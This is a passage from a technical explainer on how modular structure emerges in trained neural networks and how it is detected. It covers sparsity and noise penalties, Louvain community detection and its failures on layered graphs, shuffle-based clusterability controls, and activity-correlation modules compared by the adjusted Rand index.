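In a second set of experiments, Ramavarapu and colleagues replaced the feed-forward policy network of an existing spiking agent with recurrent action communities. This raised the return on CartPole by 25 to 45 points. On LunarLander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, the final return rose by 36 to 41 points. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the new network only matched the old one. This was partly because the race between communities did worse than the original softmax, and the recurrent communities only made up the difference.

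These gains could come from recurrence instead of modularity, since the original policy network had neither. To see how much separation helps, Ramavarapu and colleagues varied the chance of a connection between communities from 0 to 0.5, where it equals the chance inside them and the communities disappear. They ran this sweep with and without the structural term:

- On CartPole, the return was highest with no cross-connections and no structural term.
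- Acrobot also favoured no cross-connections, but with the structural term switched on.
- On LunarLander, the best setting was a 2.5% chance of a cross-connection, with the structural term.

Returns on the curves fall, recover and fall again, so the exact optimum on each task is uncertain. The evidence is stronger that all three optima lie at the low end of the range.

#### What reward does by itself

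In the partial regime, nothing in training protects the division into action communities, and the outcome differed by task. On CartPole, the share of recurrent weight inside the communities rose from 91% to 100%, so learning from reward alone separated them completely. The share fell from 83% to 62% on Acrobot and from 77% to 31% on LunarLander. LunarLander has four actions, and spreading the weight evenly over four equal communities would leave about a quarter of it inside them, so the communities had almost disappeared.

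Yet networks in the three regimes earned similar returns on LunarLander, whether they had sealed communities or almost none, so return is a poor guide to how modular a network is. Comparing seeds doesn't give a consistent answer either. Among the 20 LunarLander networks in the partial regime, those whose weights gave a shorter record of the walk tended to earn more (rank correlation −0.79), but when Ramavarapu and colleagues computed the record from the actual spikes, networks with shorter records tended to earn less (+0.65).

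Ramavarapu and colleagues can't say why the communities dissolved. LunarLander needed 10,000 episodes of training, compared with 400 for CartPole and 500 for Acrobot, and its training penalized firing rates, which CartPole's did not. The difference may therefore come from the training set-up as much as from the task.

### Sparsity in networks with several tasks

Supervised experiments make it easier to isolate one pressure at a time. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that pruned networks were often easier to divide into groups of neurons than any of the 320 versions with randomly shuffled weights, although they were still "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

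In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) looked for specialised functions as well as sparse wiring. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to apply five arithmetic rules to the same pair of binary numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each rule had its own output neurons, but all five shared the hidden layers. They trained the network with an L1 penalty, which does not depend on the distance between neurons.

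To find out what each weight did, Shi and colleagues set it to zero and measured how much the outputs for each rule changed. They also used a cheaper estimate based on gradients, which gave a similar picture. If a share $p_r$ of a weight's total influence falls on rule $r$, its specialisation is

$$\frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}$$

This score is 0 for a weight that matters equally to all five rules and 1 for a weight that matters to only one. A weight that matters equally to two rules scores 0.375. A layer's score is an average in which influential weights count for more.

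The deepest of the three layers of weights reached a median of 0.277 over 30 runs without a penalty, and 0.883 with a penalty factor of 5. Doubling the factor to 10 gave 0.874, so the effect had levelled off. The first layer stayed much less specialised. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers work on inputs common to all the rules and may keep features that several rules share. This resembles the first version of the grid-world study, where the modules shared inputs and separated only in later layers.

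An L2 penalty, which sums squared weights, produced much less specialisation than L1 at the same factor of 5. This fits the idea that sparsity matters more than small weights, because L2 shrinks weights without pushing them all the way to zero. But an equal factor can mean a much weaker L2 penalty, since a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum under L1 and only 0.01 under L2. A stronger L2 penalty might have closed some of the gap.

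#### Keeping only one rule's weights

Shi and colleagues then ran retention tests. For each rule, they kept up to a quarter of the weights in each layer, choosing those with the most influence on the rule, and set the others to zero. With a penalty factor of 5, far fewer weights were selected, and the subnetwork stayed close to the full network's accuracy on its own rule. Without a penalty, the subnetworks were larger and retained less of the full network's accuracy. The pattern of high accuracy on the chosen rule and lower accuracy on the others also appeared with logical rules, with pairs of digit images and in a small transformer.

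The drop in accuracy on the other rules is weaker evidence of modularity than it seems. A weight leading into the outputs for $ab$ can't influence the outputs for $a+b$, so the selection for $a+b$ never includes it. The test therefore disconnects every other rule's outputs from the hidden layers and leaves them constant. Accuracy on those rules would fall in any network with separate outputs, even if every hidden neuron contributed equally to all five rules. The informative result is that a small set of weights is enough for the chosen rule.

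In a further test, Shi and colleagues chained the subnetworks together. One computed $a+b$, and another multiplied the result by $a$ to give the fifth rule, $a(a+b)$. With penalty factors of 5 and 10, the chain matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that rule, which shows that the parts can be reused without retraining. But chaining also worked without any penalty, using larger subnetworks, so reuse doesn't require the network to be very modular.

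### Sparsity that depends on distance

Even if L1 alone can produce specialisation, *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* suggests that distance changes which kind of structure appears. The study trained spiking networks with supervision to recognise spoken digits. A spike's travel time equals the distance between the two neurons, and gradient descent adjusts the neurons' positions along with the weights. Distance is therefore useful for timing but also has a disadvantage. If it were not useful, the neurons would probably all drift to the centre.

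A distance-dependent penalty produced the highest modularity in these networks, but plain L1 produced more clustering, meaning that a neuron's neighbours were more often connected to each other. These properties differ because a network can contain many triangles of connected neurons without dividing into a few separate groups.

The learned positions also matched the input to some extent, with inputs for similar sound frequencies projecting to nearby neurons, even though training had no explicit term for this. The clusters' exact functions remain unclear, and the task may be too simple to need several specialised parts.

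### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) produced modules without assigning positions to neurons or adding an explicit sparsity penalty. They trained a supervised network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a single input. The network could have computed each function in a separate channel, but ordinary training mixed the computations, as did training with noise of constant size added to the neurons' activity. When the noise grew with the activity, the network divided into four modules.

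The mathematics is simplest for one hidden layer. If a neuron with activity $h$ has noise with variance $\sigma^2|h|^\alpha$, the noise adds an average error of

$$\sigma^2 \sum w^2\,|h|^\alpha$$

where the sum runs over the connections from hidden neurons to outputs. Suppose two hidden neurons pass two inputs on to two outputs, and in one example the first input is 1 and the second is 0. If each neuron carries one input, their activities are 1 and 0, and with $\alpha = 1$ the added error is $\sigma^2$. Now let one neuron carry the sum of the inputs and the other their difference, both divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The outputs can still recover the inputs exactly, but both neurons have an activity of 0.71 and the added error rises to $1.41\sigma^2$. Keeping the signals apart is cheaper.

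With constant noise ($\alpha = 0$), both arrangements have the same penalty, $2\sigma^2$, so neither is favored. The formula then reduces to an L2 penalty, which also failed to produce modules in these experiments.

The example works because only one input is active. With less sparse inputs, noise proportional to activity did not produce modules in a linear network. Modules then required nonlinear neurons, preferably ones whose response keeps growing with their input. Neurons whose response levels off, such as tanh units, gave less modular networks.

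Qian and colleagues then replaced the noise with a penalty on $w^2h^2$, summed over all connections, and the network again divided into modules. Penalising activity alone also produced modules, but left some neurons permanently inactive. The combined penalty largely avoids this because a neuron with weak outgoing connections adds almost nothing to the penalty and can become active again later. Dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, also encouraged modules because the noise it creates grows with the square of the activity.

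Two further tests used tasks that did not separate completely, which the grid-world experiments had not tried. When the task mixed two of the inputs before applying the functions, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When the mixing came after the functions, the network kept four channels until the last layer. The penalty therefore left connections between channels where the task required them. With the penalty, the number of examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate functions.

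The results on L1 seem to conflict with those of Shi and colleagues. Qian and colleagues found that L1 made the wiring of a linear network with one hidden layer sparse but not modular. In deeper networks, L1 removed so many connections that their measure of modularity became unstable. Different measurements may explain part of the conflict. Qian and colleagues looked for groups of neurons with similar incoming weights, while Shi and colleagues measured how many rules each weight affected. A sparse network could have many weights that each affect only one rule, yet have no clear groups of neurons. The tasks also differed, so only applying both measures to the same networks would settle the question.

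### Whether divided wiring brings specialisation

A more direct approach is to encourage the weights to form clusters during training. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) did this by adding a term to the supervised training objective, with little loss of accuracy. But Béna and Goodman found that two modules can remain weakly specialised until there are almost no connections between them, so clusters in the weights don't necessarily perform different functions.

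*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) describes a similar problem with a penalty introduced by Golechha and colleagues in 2025. The penalty concentrates weights inside predefined groups of neurons, but the groups did not reliably become more specialised than those in ordinary networks. Rossigneux and Haroun make the groups compete for inputs instead of constraining the weights.

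They divide a layer of an image classifier into modules, often four. For each image, only the module with the strongest activity stays on, and the outputs of the others become zero. A softmax turns the modules' activities into a distribution $q(x)$ for each image $x$, and training adds a multiple of

$$\text{mean}\,H(q(x)) - H(\bar{q})$$

to the usual loss. $H$ is again entropy, here in natural units, and $\bar{q}$ is the average distribution over a batch of images. If every image clearly favours the same module, both entropies are 0. If every image is equally undecided between four modules, both are 1.39 and cancel out. The total reaches its minimum of −1.39 when each image clearly favours one module and the batch uses all four equally. The routing term doesn't use the images' labels, so any match between modules and classes has to develop during training.

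Rossigneux and Haroun's method reached 57.8% accuracy on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, against 58.8% for an ordinary network. They measured specialisation as the mutual information between the most active module and an image's class, which rose from 0.04 to 0.65, out of a possible 1.39. Training with Golechha and colleagues' penalty brought it to only 0.05, with 57.7% accuracy. On a second dataset, the network trained with that penalty slightly beat the ordinary one, which doesn't support Rossigneux and Haroun's claim that clustering damages accuracy.

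The low score for clustering may partly reflect the choice of measure, because competition trains the modules' activity levels to distinguish images, while the clustering penalty acts only on weights. Interventions give a more mixed result. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module selected most often for it, disabled one module at a time, and compared the drop in accuracy on that module's classes with the drop on all others.

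| Training | Hidden layer | Own classes (points lost) | Other classes (points lost) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clustering penalty | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clustering penalty | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

Competition barely improves on an ordinary network divided into arbitrary blocks in the second layer, but has a clearer advantage in the third. Even the ordinary network has a gap because the test assigns each class to the block that responds most strongly to it, and that block is likely to matter more for the class even if training did nothing to specialise it. The clustering penalty produces larger gaps than ordinary training in both layers, but it distributes the classes unevenly. In the third layer,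 it spreads them over the equivalent of about 1.7 of its four modules, while competition uses all four almost equally.

The clearest benefit of competition is that the modules it produces can work alone. In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun trained with the same added term but left all the modules on. The modules still came to favour different classes, but they had learned to rely heavily on each other, so accuracy dropped when only one could stay on at test time.

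*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that lets the user decide what each part of a network learns. During training, the user's masks multiply the gradients from each example, with a 0 blocking updates to a region and a 1 allowing them. The masks don't change how the network computes its outputs, so a region that learned nothing from an example can still influence the response to it, and the regions are not causally independent. Users also have to know which data should go where, so the method is better suited to imposing a known division than to finding out how an agent would divide a task by itself.

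## Finding modules in the weights with community detection

The drawings of the grid-world networks show two or three bundles of connections, but a reader has to judge by eye where each bundle ends. Community detection algorithms instead compute the groups from the graph of weights. Soligo and colleagues start from the Louvain algorithm, which searches for the division of the graph with the highest modularity score Q. On layered networks, that division can be wrong even when the modules have no connections between them.

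### The score and its null model

For a graph with an edge of weight $A_{ij}$ between nodes $i$ and $j$ and a total edge weight of $m$, the score is

$$Q = \sum_{s}\ \sum_{i,j \in s}\left(\frac{A_{ij}}{2m} - \frac{k_i}{2m}\cdot\frac{k_j}{2m}\right)$$

Here $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$, the total weight of its edges. The outer sum runs over the groups $s$ and the inner sum over the pairs of nodes within each group.

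The subtracted term comes from the null model, in which every edge is cut in half, each node keeps its half-edges, and the half-edges are rejoined at random. A half-edge from node $i$ meets one from node $j$ with probability $k_j/2m$, so the expected weight between the two nodes is $k_i k_j/2m$. The formula divides both this and the actual weight by $2m$, so Q is the share of the weight inside the groups minus the share expected there under random joining.

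Collecting the terms for each group gives a version that is easier to compute by hand, which Fortunato and Barthélemy use in *Resolution limit in community detection*:

$$Q = \sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{m} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $l_s$ is the weight inside group $s$ and $d_s$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Putting the whole graph into one group gives exactly 0.

A network can have a high Q without having modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy treat values above 0.3 or 0.4 as usually a clear sign of modules, but they also point out that random graphs can reach very high values by chance, so a score is meaningful only when compared with those of similar random graphs. The modular grid-world agents had a much higher mean Q than those trained without a penalty, but they also had far fewer connections, and sparse random graphs usually score higher than dense ones. A fairer baseline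 would be the modular agents' own weights, randomly shuffled.

### What the graph leaves out

Taking absolute values of the weights hides whether a connection raises or lowers a neuron's activity. If an input reaches an output along two paths whose effects cancel exactly, the graph shows two strong paths even though the input has no influence on the output.

Some versions of Q handle graphs with negative edges. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) explain in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* that these versions give high scores to groups with positive edges inside and negative edges between them. This makes sense for networks of friends and enemies, but not for a policy network, where a hidden unit that controls horizontal movement may well raise the logit for "right" and lower the one for "left". A signed score would count against putting those two actions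 in the same module, although they clearly belong together.

Treating the network as an undirected graph hides which of two connected modules can influence the other. If the only connection runs from module A to module B, disabling A can change B's outputs, but disabling B can't change A's.

The sizes of the weights are also partly arbitrary. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the graph a great deal but leaves the network's function intact. When training networks to form clusters, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* rescales each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed size and adjusts its outgoing weights to compensate.

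### The Louvain algorithm, step by step

The number of possible divisions grows far too fast to check them all, so Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, proposed a shortcut. Each node starts in a group of its own. The algorithm visits the nodes one after another, takes each out of its group, and puts it into whichever neighbouring group raises Q most, or back where it was if no move helps. From the definition of Q, moving a lone node $i$ into group $C$ changes the score by

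$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,C}}{m} - \frac{k_i\,d_C}{2m^2}$$

where $k_{i,C}$ is the weight between the node and the group. The calculation needs only the node's own edges and the group's total degree, which makes it very fast. The algorithm keeps going round until no single move raises Q. Then it shrinks each group to one node, adds up the edges between groups, and repeats the whole process on the smaller graph.

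Two separate chains of neurons show how this works and where it goes wrong. Each chain has six neurons, one per layer, joined by five links of weight 1, so $m$ is 10 across both chains. Because the chains are separate, the right answer is two modules.

Suppose the algorithm visits the neurons of a chain from first to last. The first neuron joins the second, which raises Q by 0.09, and the second stays with it. The third would raise Q by 0.07 if it joined this pair and by 0.08 if it joined the fourth neuron, so it joins the fourth. The fifth ends up with the sixth. No single move now raises Q, so the algorithm turns each pair into one node. Merging the first two pairs raises Q by another 0.04, but adding the third pair would lower it by 0.005, so the algorithm stops. It has split each chain into a group of four neurons and a group of two, with a total Q of 0.51.

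Other visiting orders cut each chain exactly in half, which gives the highest Q possible for this graph, 0.55. The correct division scores less than either. A whole chain contains 5 of the 10 links and half of the total degree, so it contributes

$$\frac{5}{10} - \left(\frac{10}{20}\right)^2 = 0.25$$

and the two chains together score 0.50. Half a chain has two links inside it and a total degree of 5, because the cut link still counts once. It contributes

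$$\frac{2}{10} - \left(\frac{5}{20}\right)^2 = 0.1375$$

and four halves score 0.55.

The null model causes the error. In a layered network, neurons can connect only to neurons in adjacent layers, but the null model joins neurons at random and allows any pair. In a whole chain, 68% of the expected weight falls on pairs that cannot connect, such as the first neuron and the last, so the chain seems to have too few links for its size. Soligo and colleagues describe the same problem in their agents, where the modules visibly ran through the full depth of the network but few of the groups that Louvain found did.

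With two equal and separate modules, cutting one into equal halves raises Q whenever the cut connections carry less than a quarter of that module's weight. In the chains they carry a fifth. The grid-world policy networks have three layers of weights, so if all three were equally heavy, a cut through the middle layer would remove a third of the module's weight and lower Q. But trained layers are rarely equally heavy, and a module made of several thin paths can also be split between the paths. Modules in deeper networks are more likely to be split because each layer holds a smaller share of a module's weight.

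### Isolation and layered null models

Soligo and colleagues keep Louvain as a starting point but judge its divisions by isolation, the measure from their ablations. For one module $C$ it is

$$I(C) = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}}$$

where $W_{\text{int}}$ is the absolute weight of the connections inside the module and $W_{\text{ext}}$ that of the connections crossing its boundary in either direction. The isolation of a division is the plain average over its modules. There is no null model, so a module loses nothing for connections it could never have had. Each whole chain scores 1, and each half scores 2/3, with two links inside and one crossing.

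Merging modules tends to raise isolation, since the connections between them become internal. A network treated as one big module would get a perfect score, so the definition sets isolation to 0 in that case. This exception applies only when all the modules are merged into one. If an agent has three completely separate modules, one for each axis, merging two of them still gives an isolation of 1. Isolation alone isn't enough to establish that three modules is the better answer, which is one reason the full method also compares the groups with the neurons' activity when it merges modules.

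Merging modules doesn't always raise the average isolation, because small modules count as much as large ones. For example, three modules with isolations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7. Merging the first two gives a module with an isolation between 0.9 and 1, but the average of the two resulting modules is at most 0.65.

Another option is to keep Q and repair its null model. Researchers already adapt the null model for other kinds of graph. In directed graphs, the expected weight of an edge depends on the total weight leaving its source node and the total weight entering its target node. *Structurally Constrained Brain Network Dynamics Reveal Reduced Functional Flexibility* (2026), which follows brain networks over time, uses a separate null model for each time window.

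A natural extension is to give each layer of weights its own null model. If neuron $i$ sends a total weight of $s_i$ to the next layer, neuron $j$ in that layer receives a total of $t_j$, and all the weights between the two layers sum to $W$, then the expected weight between $i$ and $j$ is $s_i t_j / W$. Pairs of neurons in non-adjacent layers have an expected weight of zero. In the example, each possible link then has an expected weight of 0.5.

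| Division of each chain | Standard Q | Directed Q | Layered Q | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three neurons and three | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Four neurons and two | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Adding direction alone makes the error slightly worse, because a directed null model still allows connections that skip layers. The layered null model gives the right order, and Louvain could use it by changing only the formula for the gain from a move. But two chains are a very easy case, and the layered score would need to be tested on trained policy networks before anyone relied on it.

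### Inputs that feed many neurons

Louvain's second problem with policy networks is at the input layer. Input neurons often send strong connections to many hidden neurons, so a group made of one input and the hidden neurons it feeds can have a high Q even though it covers only one layer of weights and mixes neurons from different modules.

This can happen even in a small graph. For example, two modules might each be a chain of three neurons joined by links of weight 1, with one shared input that has a link of weight 2 to the first neuron of each chain. Keeping both chains whole and adding the input to one of them gives a Q of 0.22. Grouping the input with the first neuron of both chains, and leaving the rest of each chain as a separate group, gives 0.29. Louvain would therefore tend to group the modules' first neurons together and separate them from the modules' outputs.

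The "go to key" task has an input like this, which identifies the correct key. Both movement modules need the input, and Soligo and colleagues found that both kept using it at every penalty strength they tried. They therefore modified the algorithm to create "internal" Louvain, which leaves out the input neurons, finds groups among the remaining neurons, and then assigns each input to the group it connects to most strongly. In the small graph, this leaves two chains of two links each, and the correct division has the highest Q.

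A method that puts each neuron in exactly one group must still assign the shared input to one module, even though in the example it is tied equally to both chains. An input listed under one module may therefore matter just as much to the other. Under the layered null model, the shared input's connections add nothing to the score whichever module it is assigned to, because it feeds everything in the next layer and its connections are exactly as strong as expected. The correct division then scores 0.25 and the mixed one 0.13.

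Internal Louvain gave a higher mean isolation than the standard algorithm on the trained agents at all eight penalty strengths, although the gain was often small. Mean isolation rose from 0.67 to 0.77 at a penalty factor of 0.03, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 at 0.15. Part of the gain could come from finding fewer, larger groups, since merging groups can raise isolation. Leaving out the inputs also doesn't stop the algorithm from splitting a long module between hidden layers.

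### Small modules, unstable divisions and the Leiden algorithm

Maximising Q can also merge modules that should stay separate. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed this with a ring of 30 clusters, each with five nodes all connected to one another and a single link to the next cluster. Dividing the ring into its 30 clusters gives a Q of 0.876, but joining neighbouring clusters in pairs gives 0.888. They called this the resolution limit. In a graph with $L$ equal links, two modules can merge in this way if each has fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links, even when only one link connects them. For a pruned policy network with 100 equal connections, the threshold would be about seven internal links.

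Maximising Q can both merge small modules and cut long ones, because the size of the groups that give the highest Q depends on the size of the whole graph. *Local resolution-limit-free Potts model for community detection* (2008) notes that Q can miss small communities and split large ones incorrectly.

Blondel and colleagues, who invented Louvain, at first thought their method largely avoided the limit. On the ring, the first round of moves finds the 30 clusters and the second joins them in pairs, so a user can still see the separate clusters in the intermediate result. In their 2023 review, they are more cautious and remind users that Louvain inherits the limits of the score it maximises.

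A common remedy is to multiply the null-model term by a resolution parameter $\gamma$. Values above 1 lead to smaller groups and values below 1 to larger ones. For the two chains, the correct division scores $1 - \gamma/2$ and the halves score $0.8 - \gamma/4$, so any $\gamma$ below 0.8 gives the right answer. But when the modules are unknown, so is the right value, and there may be no single good one. *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* (Xiang and Hu, 2011) showed that as the resolution rises, large communities may break up before small ones become visible. This could happen in an agent with one large module and several small ones.

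Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, worked out which methods avoid the resolution limit altogether, including a score that compares the graph with a constant instead of a random graph. The map equation is much less affected than Q, according to *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014). Neither result was about layers, and a constant null model would still penalize a chain for every pair of neurons in distant layers.

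The chains also show how much the result can depend on the order in which Louvain visits the nodes. In larger graphs, many different divisions can have almost the same Q, and *Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy* (2026) addresses how to choose a typical one. The brain-network study ran the algorithm 100 times for each person. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) studies language models that send each input to a few of many subnetworks, and applies Louvain to a graph of which subnetworks are active together. It checks the results with four random seeds and a second algorithm, although its main figures come from one seed. It treats each layer separately, which avoids the problem with layered graphs but can't find a module that spans several layers.

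Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) introduced the second algorithm, Leiden, in *From Louvain to Leiden*. They found that up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. In a policy network, a disconnected community would be one module made of groups of neurons with no connection between them. Leiden guarantees that every community is connected, and it runs faster. But it only improves the search, so if it maximises the standard Q, it is more likely than Louvain to find the division of the chains that scores 0.55, even though that division is wrong.

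### Clusters in networks trained without a modularity penalty

All the grid-world agents with clear modules were trained with a penalty that encouraged modularity. Filan, Casper, Hod and colleagues asked whether ordinary training also produces clusters. They studied supervised image classifiers, first in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* and then in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which replaced it. The work is several years old and involved no agents, but its control experiment is still useful.

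They did not use Q or Louvain. Their measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{weight leaving cluster } i}{\text{total degree of cluster } i}$$

A low n-cut means that little weight crosses between clusters. They found clusters with spectral clustering, which computes the first $k$ eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the graph. These eigenvectors give each neuron $k$ coordinates. Strongly connected neurons tend to have similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm then sorts the neurons into $k$ groups. The user has to choose $k$ in advance (the later paper mostly uses 12). Soligo and colleagues reject spectral clustering because of this requirement and because the eigenvectors take a lot of computation in large networks.

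For the control, the researchers randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, clustered the result in the same way, and repeated this 50 times. Each weight stays in its layer, so the shuffled networks contain no impossible connections, which is an advantage over the null model in Q. But shuffling doesn't preserve each neuron's total weight, so a network with a few very strongly connected neurons could differ from its shuffled versions for that reason alone.

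The main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Some were pruned until 90% of their weights were zero, and some were trained with dropout. The table gives the averages for five networks of each kind on handwritten digits. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leads out of the cluster.

| Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Share of weight leaving a cluster |
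|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 83% |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |

All 20 of these networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their 50 shuffles, so the clusters are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the clusters are weak. Even with pruning and dropout, 70% of the weight at a typical cluster connects to neurons outside it, compared with 77% after shuffling. Pruning lowers the n-cut of shuffled networks almost as much as that of trained ones, so most of its effect comes from having fewer connections. Dropout, however, widens the gap between the trained networks and their shuffles. The researchers had thought it might do the opposite, by encouraging neurons to rely on many others. Qian and colleagues' later work on noise that grows with activity offers a possible explanation.

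Penalties on the weights had inconsistent effects. After training with L1 and pruning, the digit networks had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled versions averaged 2.72. Shuffling such sparse layers probably leaves small groups with almost no outside connections, which lowers the n-cut without creating meaningful modules. The researchers saw a related problem with L2, where some trained networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks until the problem disappeared. But on a task of computing many polynomials at once, all five pruned networks trained with L1 were more clusterable than every shuffled version. For agents trained with a sparsity penalty, a comparison with shuffled weights therefore needs a check that shuffling hasn't split the networks into nearly disconnected groups.

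The researchers ran several further experiments to find the cause of the clusters. Networks trained on random images with random labels, too many to memorise, were no more clusterable than shuffled copies of themselves. When the set was small enough for networks to memorise without dropout, all ten of those networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning something, not from the training procedure alone. The positions of the remaining connections can't fully explain the clusters either, because the trained networks were still more clusterable than copies in which only the non-zero weights were shuffled.

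The task also matters. In one version, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could process the two halves separately before combining them. Pruned networks beat the average of their shuffles by 0.72 on this task, but by only 0.11 when both halves showed the same digit and the network had to identify it. This fits the grid-world results, where the modules followed a division already present in the task.

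The findings do not carry over to every network or every choice of $k$:

- In the first paper, which used four clusters and 320 shuffles, only one of ten pruned networks trained on small colour photographs (converted to grey) beat all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than every shuffle. With dropout, nine of ten beat them all.
- None of the small convolutional networks (which apply the same filters across an image) beat its shuffles after pruning.
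- Six large, publicly available classifiers trained on ImageNet each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but sometimes narrowly. For one of them, the n-cut was 4.13 against an average of 4.19.
- With two clusters, no digit or clothing classifier was significantly clusterable.

The last result is the most relevant to the two-dimensional grid worlds, where the modules come in pairs. It suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to divide a network cleanly into two halves, at least in image classifiers.

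None of this shows what the clusters do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a later paper from the same group, Hod, Filan and colleagues tested clusters for importance (how much the network's performance depends on them) and coherence (how consistently their neurons respond to the same features of the input). They concluded that dividing a network's graph can reveal groups of neurons with specialised functions. Measuring coherence requires running the network on inputs, because the weights alone don't show which features each neuron responds to.

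## Finding modules in the activity of neurons

The weights show which neurons can influence each other, but not which of them are active together while the agent plays. Soligo and colleagues therefore find a second set of modules in the neurons' activity and use it to correct the set that Louvain finds in the weights. This clearly improves the two scores in their benchmark, but the method maximises those same scores. Neurons can also be active together without having the same function.

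### From activations to a second set of modules

The researchers let a trained agent play 10,000 episodes and record the activation of every neuron. For each pair of neurons $i$ and $j$, they calculate the Pearson correlation coefficient

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(i, j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

The covariance $\mathrm{cov}(i, j)$ is positive when two neurons tend to be above or below their average activations at the same time. Dividing it by both standard deviations, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, removes the effect of scale. The coefficient is 1 if the neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Before pruning, a network for the two-dimensional obstacle task has 76 neurons, including inputs and outputs, which form 2,850 pairs.

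The coefficients become the edges of a new graph, which Louvain divides into groups. An edge can join neurons in any two layers, so a module that spans the whole network no longer looks too thinly connected for its size. Running the episodes takes most of the computing time, and the graphics card's 24 GB of memory can hold at most 10,000 of them. For larger networks, Soligo and colleagues suggest processing smaller regions separately.

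Outputs in the same module can be negatively correlated. If the logits for "right" and "left" are dx and −dx, their correlation is −1, although both actions belong to the horizontal module. It is unclear from the description of the method whether it ignores the sign. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025), a study of recurrent networks, uses absolute values, which would keep the two actions in the same module.

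The null model in Q is also a poor fit for correlations. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (MacMahon and Garlaschelli, 2013) shows that it biases the search for groups, and that the bias grows as the true groups become more unequal in size. Two unrelated neurons should have a correlation of about zero, but the null model assigns them a higher value if they correlate strongly with other neurons. For example, suppose a network has one group of ten neurons and two groups of two, with perfect correlation inside each group. The expected correlation under the null model is then 0.86 between two neurons in the large group, but only 0.01 between neurons from different small groups. If the small groups happen to have a correlation of 0.02 with each other, merging them raises Q.

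MacMahon and Garlaschelli replace this null model with one from random matrix theory. It predicts the largest eigenvalue that a correlation matrix would have if $N$ series of $T$ samples were pure noise:

$$\lambda_+ = \left(1 + \sqrt{N/T}\right)^2$$

Only eigenvalues above the limit expected from sampling noise count as structure. For 76 neurons and 10,000 samples, this limit is 1.18, close to the value of 1 for uncorrelated neurons. Sampling noise is therefore a small problem in the grid worlds, even if each episode counts as a single sample, and the unsuitable null model is probably a larger one.

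### Measuring agreement with the adjusted Rand index

The weights and the activity now give two groupings of the same neurons. They agree on a pair of neurons if both put the pair in one group or both separate it. The share of pairs on which they agree is the Rand index, but it can be high by chance, so Soligo and colleagues use the adjusted Rand index (ARI). In its standard form, this is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(S + F) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{S F}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

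Here $S$ is the number of neuron pairs that share a group in the weight-based grouping, $F$ is the number that do in the activity-based grouping, and $A$ is the number that do in both. $E$ is the value of $A$ expected if the groups were random but kept the same sizes, and $n$ is the number of neurons. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

The two separate chains of six neurons from the discussion of Louvain make a convenient test. If each neuron passes its signal on unchanged and the chains carry unrelated signals, all the neurons in a chain have a correlation of 1. Activity then gives the right answer, two groups of six, while maximising Q on the weights cuts each chain in half. The groupings agree on 48 of the 66 pairs, or 73%, but random groups of the same sizes would agree on 53%. With $A = 12$, $S = 12$ and $F = 30$, $E$ is 5.45 and the ARI is

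$$\frac{12 - 5.45}{21 - 5.45} = 0.42$$

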